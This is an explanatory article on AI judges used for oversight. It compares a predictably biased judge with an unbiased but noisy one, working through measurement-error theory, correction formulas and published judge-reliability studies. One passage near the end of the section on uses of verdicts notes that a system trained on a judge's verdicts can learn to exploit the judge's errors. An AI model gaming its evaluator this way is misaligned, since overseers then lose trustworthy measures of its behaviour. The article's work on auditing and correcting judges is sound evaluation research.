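# Choosing between a predictably biased AI judge and an unbiased but noisy one for oversight

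## AI judges and the two ways they err

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI system. It is nearly always a large language model (LLM), the type of model that runs a chatbot. Given a task, one or more answers and grading instructions, it returns a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and some call the model an autograder. Companies use judges to evaluate what their products tell customers, researchers use them to rank models, and developers train new models on their verdicts.

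AI judges make two kinds of error. Bias pushes scores in one direction, as when a teacher marks every essay a grade too high. Noise makes scores too high on some answers and too low on others. An overseer (whoever relies on the verdicts to monitor another AI system) may have to choose between a biased judge and one that is right on average but noisy. Bias doesn't average out over many verdicts, but an overseer who knows its size can subtract it, which isn't possible with noise.

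### What a judge returns

The simplest verdict is pass or fail. Netflix has tested short messages that tell members why it recommends a title, for instance that a holiday romance resembles one they have already watched. An LLM writes each message, and three judges each check it against a different requirement, as Kong, Tan and colleagues describe in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026). A message that fails goes back to the LLM with the judge's reason, up to three times, and Netflix drops it if it still fails.

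MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part conversations, has an AI judge rate each answer from 1 to 10. In Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from real users, the judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed older model, a version of GPT-4, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Overseers accept AI judges' verdicts mainly because people cannot read everything. Netflix's system produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week during its tests, while its human raters labelled about 300. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, handles millions of messages from teachers and students each month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the 21 judges that check those messages for failures of safety, tone and teaching value. Judges can also be fairly good. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, cites earlier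 work in which judges came close to human-level agreement on open-ended answers. It also lists known faults, including sensitivity to prompt wording and a preference for the judge's own writing.

### The standard is a human process

An overseer measures a judge's errors against human labels, which are verdicts from a trusted human process that the overseer treats as the truth. Items with both a human label and a judge verdict form the calibration set. Netflix started with about 900 such items, while Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50. Items with only a judge verdict form the test set, which is usually much larger and is the set the overseer wants to know about.

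Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, cites a study in which human evaluators of generated text were also inconsistent, on about 20% of pairwise comparisons. How often raters agree also depends on the type of question. To make raters agree more often, Google Research replaced the open-ended and multi-point questions in its grading criteria for health answers with yes/no ones.

A judge is "unbiased" only relative to a chosen human process. At Netflix, in-house writing experts define the criteria and write the guidelines that the raters follow. If those experts adopted stricter guidelines, a judge that kept returning the same verdicts would be lenient by the new standard. On a numerical scale, random error in the human labels makes the judge's bias harder to estimate, but collecting more labels fixes that. If the raters themselves are biased, an overseer who corrects the judge towards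 their labels copies that bias into the judge, and collecting more labels from the same raters won't reveal it.

### Bias and noise

Take a numerical judge. Let $q$ be the human label for an output, $s$ the judge's score, and $e = s - q$ the error. The bias $b$ is the average of $e$, the part of the error that remains after averaging over many verdicts. The noise is what is left, $e - b$, which scatters around that average. It shrinks under averaging if the errors are independent of one another. A common summary of how wrong a judge is, the mean squared error, splits neatly into the two:

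$$E[e^2] = E[(b + (e-b))^2] = b^2 + 2b\,E[e-b] + E[(e-b)^2]$$

$$= b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e), \quad \text{because } E[e-b] = 0.$$

Two hypothetical judges that score outputs on a ten-point scale illustrate the formula. Judge A scores 1.5 points too high on average, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Judge B has no bias, but its noise has a standard deviation of 2. The true quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 1.

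On a single output, Judge A's mean squared error is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 and Judge B's is 0 + 2² = 4. Both are worse than the error of 1 that an overseer would get by giving every output the average quality without reading any of them. Averaging the scores of 100 outputs reduces Judge B's noise to a standard deviation of 0.2, so its average is close to the true average. Judge A's average is still about 1.5 points too high, however many outputs are averaged. But subtracting 1.5 from Judge A's scores reduces its error on a single output to 0.25, a sixteenth of Judge B's. This correction is valid only if the bias is predictable, meaning that the overseer can estimate it from labelled examples and that it stays the same on new cases.

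Judge A's offset is roughly realistic. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges on MT-Bench and found that average scores differed by about 2 points depending on the judge, so at least one judge must be off by about a point or more, whatever human standard one prefers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of MT-Bench scores into components. It finds a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 points between judges, depending on which model they score, and roughly 0.6 to 1.2 between test questions. The range for questions makes a spread of 1 in true quality look sensible, though it partly reflects how hard the questions are.

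The same split between bias and noise applies to pass/fail verdicts and pairwise comparisons. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the bias is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes this type of bias across 14 models. They recognised correct outputs very well but were poor at catching incorrect ones, which pushes the pass rate up. In pairwise comparisons, the well-known biases are towards the longer answer and the one shown first.

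### What running the judge again can remove

Noise itself has two sources, and the difference matters for anyone who hopes to fix Judge B by asking it several times. A judge may give different scores to the same output on different runs. It may also misread a particular output in the same way on every run, say because it does not follow one step of a proof. For output $i$ on run $r$,

$$e_{ir} = b + u_i + w_{ir},$$

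where $u_i$ is the error fixed to the item and $w_{ir}$ is the error that changes from run to run. Both average zero over many items. If the overseer runs the judge $R$ times on each item and averages, and the runs are independent, the mean squared error per item is

$$b^2 + \sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}.$$

Averaging repeated runs on the same item shrinks only the last term. If all of Judge B's variance of 4 comes from run-to-run noise, averaging 16 runs cuts its standard deviation from 2 to 0.5, the same as Judge A's. If 3 of the 4 units of variance instead come from errors that stay fixed for each item, 16 runs reduce the standard deviation only to 1.75, and a thousand would leave it above 1.7. Averaging over many different items still helps in both cases, as long as the errors $u_i$ are independent across items.

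Yagubyan measured run-to-run noise in real judges by putting 29 questions to two small OpenAI models, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. The rate varied widely by question. Around three in ten questions produced no dissent, while on one question 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which was possible because ties counted as a third outcome. The design raised the average by using pairs of answers that were close in quality and by shuffling their order between trials. Because of the shuffling, some of the flips may be order effects and not pure chance.

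Ayyagari's test is stricter. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on identical inputs with its temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, set to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, and the least stable judge in the study changed up to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. The instability is therefore mostly in close calls.

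Numerical scores also vary between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings on MT-Bench clustered near the top of the scale, averaging 9.58, and Ayyagari found that the higher-scoring model in a pair changed between runs in 5.4% of first-turn comparisons.

Haiku's 0.13% flip rate does not show that it is accurate, because a judge that passed every item would never flip. To separate bias from noise, an overseer needs repeated runs and human labels on the same items. *Skewed Score* (2025), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a statistical model for this kind of analysis, with separate terms for the grader and the item, but demonstrates it only on simulated data.

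### Google's advice on auditing judges

Developers are still working out how to check for these errors. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), published on a trade site on 30 October 2026, describes new guidance in which Google says that "LLM judges are not objective arbiters of truth" and recommends a three-part audit. Teams should first run the judge several times on the same output and calculate how much the scores vary. They should then measure how often its verdicts agree with those of human experts, correcting for chance agreement. Finally, they should use more than one judge, either giving each judge a single criterion or having at least two different models assess the same output.

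The first check measures only $w$, the run-to-run noise. The third can expose a bias that one model has and another lacks, but two models with the same bias will agree with each other. The human comparison is therefore the main way to detect bias. Correcting it for chance is a good idea because if 95% of outputs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time and catches no failures. A chance-corrected measure gives that judge a score of zero.

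Agreement is a misleading measure for choosing between Judge A and Judge B, though, because it doesn't distinguish errors that can be removed from errors that can't. If both judges' errors follow a bell curve, Judge A lands within half a point of the human score on about 2% of outputs, and Judge B on about 20%. An auditor who counts matches would choose Judge B. Correcting for chance would not help Judge A, since it only discounts the matches that guessing would have produced. But subtracting 1.5 from all of Judge A's scores would put 68% of them within half a point of the human score. An audit should therefore record the average signed error and the spread around it separately.

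### Four uses of a verdict

Which of the two numbers matters more depends on what the overseer does with the verdicts.

One use of an AI judge is to estimate an average, such as the share of a product's answers that are acceptable. Over a large test set, noise mostly cancels out, but bias remains in the estimate.

Judges are also used to compare systems. If Judge A scores two models 1.5 points too high, the gap between them is still correct, so a shared bias does no harm to the comparison even if nobody has measured it. But real biases may not be shared. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which there was prior reason to expect one to beat the other. Twelve of the expected orderings held on every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held under every judge that evaluated them. Of the other seven, three failed because judges disagreed with each other, two because a judge's own results were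 unstable, and two because all the judges contradicted the expected ordering. A bias that raised every model's score equally could not have changed the order of any pair.

Overseers also use judges to decide on single outputs, such as whether to block a message or send a session to a human reviewer. Errors in these decisions don't average out across items, so each one matters, and one kind is usually worse than the other. When Netflix tunes its judges, it weights detecting bad messages three times as heavily as detecting good ones, because it can rewrite a good message that the judge rejects but cannot recall a bad one that a member has read. Where failures are rare, even a slight lean towards flagging overwhelms reviewers with false alarms. At MagicSchool, only 0.6% of flags pointed to a real failure before Russell's team changed the judges and their instructions, and 49% did afterwards.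 Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had models score the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus, so an alarm threshold that suits one judge can be wrong for another.

Finally, developers use judges to select or train a system. Netflix's retry loop is a mild case of selection. The writing model keeps trying until a message passes or the retries run out, and each extra attempt adds another chance that the judge wrongly passes a bad message. Training repeats this on a far larger scale, and the system can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

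## Which errors can be corrected: measurement-error theory

Subtracting 1.5 corrects Judge A's scores because its bias is the same on every output. Other errors need a different correction, and some can't be corrected. Statisticians worked most of this out long before AI judges, for instruments such as mental tests, diet questionnaires and medical diagnoses. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how random error weakens a correlation and how to correct for this. In 1954 Bross examined how mistaken diagnoses affect the usual tests for a difference between two groups, in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables*. The standard textbooks are Wayne Fuller's *Measurement Error Models* (1987), which covers linear models, and *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models* by Raymond Carroll and co-authors (second edition 2006).

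*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies measurement-error theory to AI judges by treating the judge's verdict as a faulty measurement of the human label.

### A constant offset

In the simplest case the judge's score is

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is the same for every output and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero. The overseer estimates $b$ by averaging $s - q$ over the calibration set. The standard error of that estimate is the noise's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so 25 human labels fix Judge A's offset to within about 0.1. Running the judge again cannot reveal $b$, because every run contains it.

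Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the offsets of 12 models that scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. All 12 correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so an overseer who chose a judge by correlation would have missed a 219-point difference in average scores.

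Sunkavalli then used human-scored essays to estimate each judge's offset and subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. The root-mean-square error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten labelled essays, and to 160 with a hundred. Most of the error was therefore not an offset. Some of it may come from the human scores, which were supplied by online correction services that gave each essay a single score. The correction matters more when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction and 10% after it, while wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%.

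### A compressed scale

Some judges stretch or squeeze the scale as well as shifting it:

$$s = a + cq + \varepsilon.$$

If $c$ is below 1, the judge's scores differ less than the outputs do. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, supplies a case in which both constants are easy to work out. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten claims, and Zhu had constructed the answers so that the claims in each were known in advance. The model accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. For an answer with $q$ claims present, its expected count is therefore

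$$0.999q + 0.104(10 - q) \approx 1.04 + 0.895q.$$

Haiku was lenient by 0.46 claims on average, but according to the line, it credits about one claim too many to an answer with nothing right and almost none to a perfect answer. Subtracting 0.46 from every score would therefore be wrong at both ends. The proper correction is $(s - a)/c$. Estimating $a$ and $c$ requires human labels on outputs of varied quality, because labels on excellent answers alone provide little information about the slope. Dividing by $c$ also increases the noise, by only 12% for Haiku but to four times its original size for a judge with $c = 0.25$.

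*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM evaluators compressed their scores by avoiding the extremes. Random errors in the human scores can also make a judge's scores look compressed when they aren't. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But an essay can land in the top fifth partly because a human happened to overrate it, and a judge that doesn't repeat the mistake will score it lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that each had two human raters, sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other's. The compression remained in two sets, was absent in a third and reversed in the fourth.

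A judge's scores can also stop distinguishing between outputs at one end of the scale. Judge A adds 1.5 points and the scale stops at 10, so, leaving noise aside, every output with a true quality above 8.5 scores 10. Subtracting 1.5 turns all of these scores into 8.5. The overseer can still use human labels to estimate the average quality of the outputs that score 10, which is enough to correct an overall average. But no correction can separate an 8.6 from a 9.9, because both score 10. To separate them, the overseer would need to measure again, for example with stricter grading instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 9.58 on MT-Bench suggests that this ceiling is a practical problem.

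Pass rates follow a line of the same shape. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly bad outputs it fails. If a share $\theta$ of the outputs is good, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = (1 - \text{specificity}) + J\theta, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

Youden's index, $J$, takes the place of the slope $c$. The Rogan–Gladen formula solves this equation for $\theta$, which works only if $J$ isn't zero. At $J = 0$ the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its pass rate doesn't depend on $\theta$.

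### Classical noise and attenuation

Classical noise is error that averages zero and has nothing to do with the true quality: $s = q + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ independent of $q$. An overseer can't subtract it from a single score, but its effect on correlations is predictable. Write $\sigma_q^2$ for the variance of true quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for that of the noise. The covariance of $s$ and $q$ is just $\sigma_q^2$, since the noise is unrelated to $q$, and so

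$$\mathrm{corr}(s,q) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}} = \sqrt{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

The ratio $\lambda$ is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. A constant offset $b$ does not appear in the formula, because adding it to every score changes neither the variance nor the covariance.

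Judge A's reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and its correlation with true quality is about 0.89. Judge B's reliability is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and its correlation is about 0.45. Correlation therefore ranks the two judges by noise alone. That ranking is right if the overseer can remove Judge A's offset, but it may be wrong otherwise.

Noise in a judge's scores shrinks their correlations with other variables by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the scores' reliability. If true quality has a correlation of 0.6 with user satisfaction, the overseer would measure about 0.54 with Judge A's scores and 0.27 with Judge B's. Udny Yule's early textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* proves this result and adds that collecting more observations does not remove the shrinkage. Spearman's correction removes it by dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If both variables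 are measured with noise, the divisor is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The correction also widens the margin of error, by a factor of about 2.2 for Judge B, so it does not make the estimate any more precise.

The human scores may be noisier than the judge's. On one of Sunkavalli's English essay sets, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.69 with a trained rater's, while a second trained rater's correlated at only 0.62. If the two raters are equally reliable and all the errors are independent, 0.62 is the reliability of a single rater, and the judge's correlation with an error-free human score would be 0.69/√0.62, or about 0.88. Error in the rater's scores multiplies the slope of a fitted line by the full reliability, $\lambda$, as Carroll and Ruppert (2002) derive in a course based on their textbook. An overseer who regressed a judge's scores on such a rater's would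 therefore find a slope of 0.62 even if the judge did not compress the scale.

The overseer needs $\lambda$ to apply these corrections. The usual way to estimate the noise is to measure the same items repeatedly, which assumes that errors are independent from one measurement to the next. This assumption is often false for an AI judge. If 3 of Judge B's 4 units of noise variance come from errors that repeat each time it judges the same item, the scores from two runs on the same outputs have a correlation of (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 1) = 0.8, because the repeated errors look like real differences in quality. An overseer who used that correlation as the reliability would rate Judge B as highly as Judge A, although Judge B's true reliability is 0.2.

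Sunkavalli's results suggest that real judges have this problem. Disagreements between judges over particular essays made up 14.3% of the variance in scores, and variation between runs made up only 7.8%. After one run, nine of the 12 judges were self-consistent enough to meet a common standard of 0.80 for dependability. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from the human raters than the raters were from each other.

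Reliability also depends on which outputs the judge scores. If the outputs' true quality had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, Judge B's reliability would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 with no change in the judge. Zhu found a similar effect in KR-20, a reliability coefficient based on how consistently a checklist's items rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free labels, so it barely reflected Haiku's mistakes. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

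In a nutrition example from Carroll and Ruppert, nurses in Boston and a national sample were given the same diet questionnaire. The variance of the differences between paired measurements was almost the same in both groups, 47 and 45, but the variance of their sums was 152 among the nurses and 296 in the national sample. If the errors are independent, those figures imply a reliability of about 0.53 for the nurses and about 0.74 for the national sample. An overseer reusing an estimate from another project should therefore carry over the noise variance but recalculate the reliability.

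### Berkson error

Classical noise scatters scores around the true quality. In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true quality scatters around the score:

$$q = s + \eta, \quad \text{with } \eta \text{ independent of } s.$$

This kind of error arises when one value is used for every member of a group. *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* (2025) describes it in occupational health, where researchers assign the same exposure level to a group of workers whose individual exposures vary around that level. An AI judge would produce the same error if it gave a chatbot one rating per topic and the overseer applied that rating to every answer on the topic.

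If a judge rates every answer at its topic's true average, the ratings have Berkson error but no bias to remove. The overall average and the slope of a line predicting user satisfaction from the ratings are both correct, though individual answers scatter more widely around the line. Repeated runs won't reveal this error, because a steady judge gives the same topic rating each time. Human labels on individual answers show how much quality varies within a topic, but they can't recover the quality of unlabelled answers.

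Overseers sometimes deliberately turn classical noise into Berkson error by replacing each score with the average human label of the outputs that received it. Chen and colleagues call this the best way to translate a verdict into an estimate of the truth. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the translation multiplies a score's distance from the average by the reliability, $\lambda$. An output that Judge B scores 3 points above average then counts as 0.6 above. Because reliability depends on the mix of outputs, a translation learned on one mix can be wrong for another.

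### Error that depends on the output or its producer

A judge's error may also depend on something other than quality:

$$s = q + b + \gamma z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $z$ could be the length of the answer, or a marker that equals 1 if a particular model wrote it. When an overseer compares groups of outputs, the error is non-differential if outputs of equal quality have the same probability of receiving any given score in every group, and differential otherwise.

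Non-differential error is fairly benign in a comparison. Lawrence and Taylor summarise what Bross showed for two groups with equal rates of misclassification. The test becomes less likely to detect a real difference, but it doesn't raise false alarms more often than it should. The equation for the pass rate explains why. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two systems, then

$$p_1 - p_2 = J(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

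On average, systems with equal true pass rates get equal measured pass rates, and a true difference shrinks but keeps its direction if $J$ is positive. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, true pass rates of 90% and 50% give measured rates of 82% and 50%.

Differential error has no such guarantee. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, errors related to a study's variables can push a result in any direction and even reverse its sign. Suppose Judge A's offset averages 1.5 because it is 0.5 on short answers and 2.5 on long ones, with equal numbers of each. If one chatbot writes only long answers and another only short ones, the first gains a false lead of 2 points. Subtracting 1.5 from every score does not remove that lead.

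Length seems to affect LLM judges more than it affects people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Length is a legitimate clue to verbosity, so the relevant evidence is the gap between the two correlations. The model used to produce the work can also matter. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge agreed more closely with human raters on work produced with Claude models than on work produced with GPT models.

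*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how a good overall score can hide differential error. Six models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, under prompts that applied different amounts of pressure. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with an LLM for unclear cases, flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of clean responses, depending on the prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, a statistical test could not rule out that the underlying rates were equal.

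Crayton's stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. According to the scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. According to a reference rater, the rise was 2.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The 7.0-point difference had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. The reference rater was itself an LLM, so the study shows that the disagreement between two automatic raters varies with the prompt, but it is only indirect evidence about human judgement.

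Crayton also gives an exact formula for the distortion. Let $p_j$ be the true share of bad responses in group $j$, $\alpha_j$ the share of clean responses that the scorer wrongly flags, and $\beta_j$ the share of bad responses that it misses. Then

$$\text{measured gap} - \text{true gap} = b_1 - b_2, \qquad b_j = \alpha_j(1 - p_j) - \beta_j p_j.$$

When bad responses are rare, group differences in wrong flags distort the gap more than group differences in missed bad responses. If 5% of responses are bad in both groups, a 3-point difference in $\alpha$ distorts the gap by 2.85 points, while a 3-point difference in $\beta$ distorts it by 0.15 points. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* found a similar pattern in medical screening, where differences in false-positive rates between groups caused most of the bias.

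An overseer can correct differential error by estimating it separately in each group, but this requires human labels from every group. The overseer also needs labels to check for differential error in the first place. Carroll and Ruppert stress that the assumption of non-differential error can't be tested unless the true values are available for some items.

### What makes a bias correctable

An overseer can correct a bias if it meets four conditions. One is that the overseer can estimate the bias, which requires enough human labels in each group and labels that are right on average. Crayton tried to correct another comparison between prompts using error rates from the 48 audited responses per prompt. The correction reduced the scorer's gap from 11.3 points to 3.2, compared with the reference rater's 7.0, but the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. The correction was legitimate, but it used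 too few labels to be useful.

The bias must also be stable between the calibration set and the test set. Carroll and Ruppert recommend using data from the current study, since estimates from elsewhere may not apply. For an overseer, that means labelling a random sample of the outputs being judged. Labelling only the difficult ones helps find faults but gives misleading error rates. In Crayton's study, the scorer with an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample had an F1 of 0.669 on a sample weighted towards hard cases.

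The correction must be invertible, so that different levels of quality lead to different average scores. A slope close to zero is almost as bad as a slope of zero. With a slope of $c = 0.1$, undoing the compression would turn 0.5 points of noise into 5 points.

Finally, the error that remains after the correction must be independent of anything the correction leaves out. How much a violation matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. If Judge A's offset is 0.5 on short answers and 2.5 on long ones, subtracting 1.5 gives the right average when half the answers are long. If the chatbot starts writing long answers 80% of the time, the average offset rises to 2.1 and the corrected average is 0.6 points too high, even though the judge hasn't changed.

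## When the correctable judge has the smaller error

Even when Judge A's bias meets all four conditions, the overseer has to estimate the offset from a limited number of human labels, and any error in that estimate carries over to every corrected score. Judge B needs no such estimate if it really is unbiased. Which judge comes closer to the truth depends mainly on how many outputs the overseer is averaging.

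### The crossover point

Let Judge A's noise have variance $\sigma_A^2$ and Judge B's have variance $\sigma_B^2$. The offset estimated from the $m$ items of the calibration set is

$$\hat b = b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varepsilon_j.$$

Subtracting $\hat b$ from A's average score on the $n$ items of the test set removes $b$ and leaves an error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varepsilon_j.$$

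The two sums come from different items. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the expected squared error is $\sigma_A^2/n + \sigma_A^2/m$. Judge B's average contains only its own noise, with variance $\sigma_B^2/n$. Multiplying both by $n$ shows that the corrected Judge A is more accurate when

$$\sigma_A^2\left(1 + \frac{n}{m}\right) < \sigma_B^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < m\left(\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2} - 1\right).$$

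Suppose the overseer has 50 human labels. On a single item, Judge A's expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.255, against 4 for Judge B. Judge B's variance is 16 times Judge A's, so their expected squared errors are equal at 50 × 15 = 750 items. At 1,000 items, Judge B's error is slightly smaller, at 0.004 against 0.00525 for Judge A.

This advantage matters little in practice. The square roots of those figures are 0.072 and 0.063, so both averages are typically off by about the same amount on a ten-point scale. Judge A's typical error stays at about 0.07 points however large the test set grows. An overseer who needs a smaller error can collect more labels, and 200 of them would move the crossover to 3,000 items.

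Noisy human labels, by contrast, lower the crossover. If the raters' scores scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, each comparison between Judge A and a rater contains both errors, so the variance of the estimated offset rises from 0.005 to (0.25 + 1)/50 = 0.025. The crossover then falls to 150 items.

### Checking that Judge B is unbiased

Judge B is the better choice at 1,000 items only if the overseer knows that it has no bias, and its scores alone can't show this. Pavese (2012) notes in *Corrections and Input Quantities in GUM-Compliant Models* that, under the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, people should make every effort to find systematic errors and should correct the ones they recognise. Finding an AI judge's systematic errors takes human labels, and Judge B's noise makes each label less informative about its bias.

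With 50 labels, the estimate of Judge B's bias has a standard error of 2/√50, or about 0.28. If the overseer subtracts this estimate, as it does for Judge A, the correction adds 4/50 = 0.08 to Judge B's squared error. At 1,000 items the total is 0.084, which is 16 times Judge A's. The ratio is the same for a test set of any size, because the same formula now gives both judges' squared errors.

| Items averaged | Judge A, corrected from 50 labels | Judge B, if known to be unbiased | Judge B, corrected from 50 labels |
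|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 4 | 4.08 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.00525 | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| 10,000 | 0.005025 | 0.0004 | 0.0804 |

The overseer could instead test Judge B for bias and leave its scores alone if the test finds none. With 50 labels, though, a standard significance test would miss a half-point bias more than half the time, and that bias would add 0.25 to the squared error. Judge B loses its lead at 1,000 items if its bias exceeds 0.035 points. Narrowing the 95% interval for the bias to ±0.035 would take about 12,000 labels, and an overseer who could collect that many could label the whole test set instead.

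*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar result. Ten people rated the sentiment of each of 501 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. LLM judges then scored the same sentences, as did TextBlob and VADER, two older programs that rely on word lists and fixed rules. The older programs looked less biased. TextBlob's average error was 0.02 points and VADER's was 0.05, while the LLM judges' averaged 0.07 in size across 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale. On individual sentences, however, TextBlob was off by 1.46 points on average and VADER by 1.18, compared with 0.37 for the LLM judges.

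TextBlob's low bias is also less certain than it looks. If its errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.8 points, so the bias estimate from 501 human-labelled sentences has a standard error of about 0.08. A true bias of 0.18 would still fit the data.

Statistics that need no labels don't solve the problem. Zhu examined a dependability index that readers can easily mistake for the probability that a pass/fail decision is correct. The index was between 0.54 and 0.68 even when the verdicts contained no errors.

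The overseer could also ignore the judge and average the human labels. Suppose the aim is to estimate the average quality of a long stream of outputs, and people label 50 chosen at random. Since true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the labels alone give a squared error of 1/50 = 0.02. With an unlimited test set, the squared error is 0.005 using Judge A corrected from the same labels, and 0.08 using Judge B corrected the same way. Subtracting an estimated offset is therefore more accurate than using the labels alone only if the judge's noise has a smaller variance than true quality does, which means a reliability above one half. Judge B still helps a little if the overseer first multiplies its scores by its reliability of 0.2, which lowers the squared error to 0.016.

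*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent condition for pass rates, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a large calibration set. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that a corrected judge cannot beat the labels alone at any pass rate unless both exceed about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

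### When people are the noisy judge

A noisy judge is unbiased by design when the target is the average of such judges' answers. Suppose an overseer wants to know what percentage of women would call a comment toxic. A randomly chosen woman's answer is right on average, but a single yes or no is a very noisy estimate of a percentage. A language model asked to estimate the percentage gives nearly the same answer every time, though that answer may be wrong.

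Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, work out when the model is the better choice. If $f$ is the true share, one person's answer has variance $f(1-f)$. Let $\mu$ be the model's bias on that comment and $V$ the variance of its estimates. One estimate from the model beats one person's answer when

$$\mu^2 + V < f(1-f).$$

If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, one woman's answer has an expected squared error of 0.24 as an estimate of that share. A model that always estimates 80% has a squared error of 0.04, the same as the average of six women's answers. If 95% would call the comment toxic, the expected squared error of one woman's answer is only 0.0475, so a model that is 20 points off is barely more accurate than one woman's answer. The model's advantage is therefore greatest on comments that divide the group.

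For the average of $k$ estimates from the same kind of source, whether people guessing a group's opinion or runs of a model, the general formula is

$$\text{mean squared error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. As with repeated runs of a judge, only the last term shrinks with averaging.

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and the share of each group who did was treated as the true value for that group. One estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. The small human samples came from the same answers that defined the true values, which if anything favours the humans.

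The models also did better than people asked to guess the group's opinion. Those people tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, so they were biased as well as noisy.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make a model like Judge B more like Judge A. The researchers compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. For Gemma 3 12B, post-training raised average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10 but cut the variance from 0.033 to about 0.001. The post-trained models had the smaller squared error on a single estimate.

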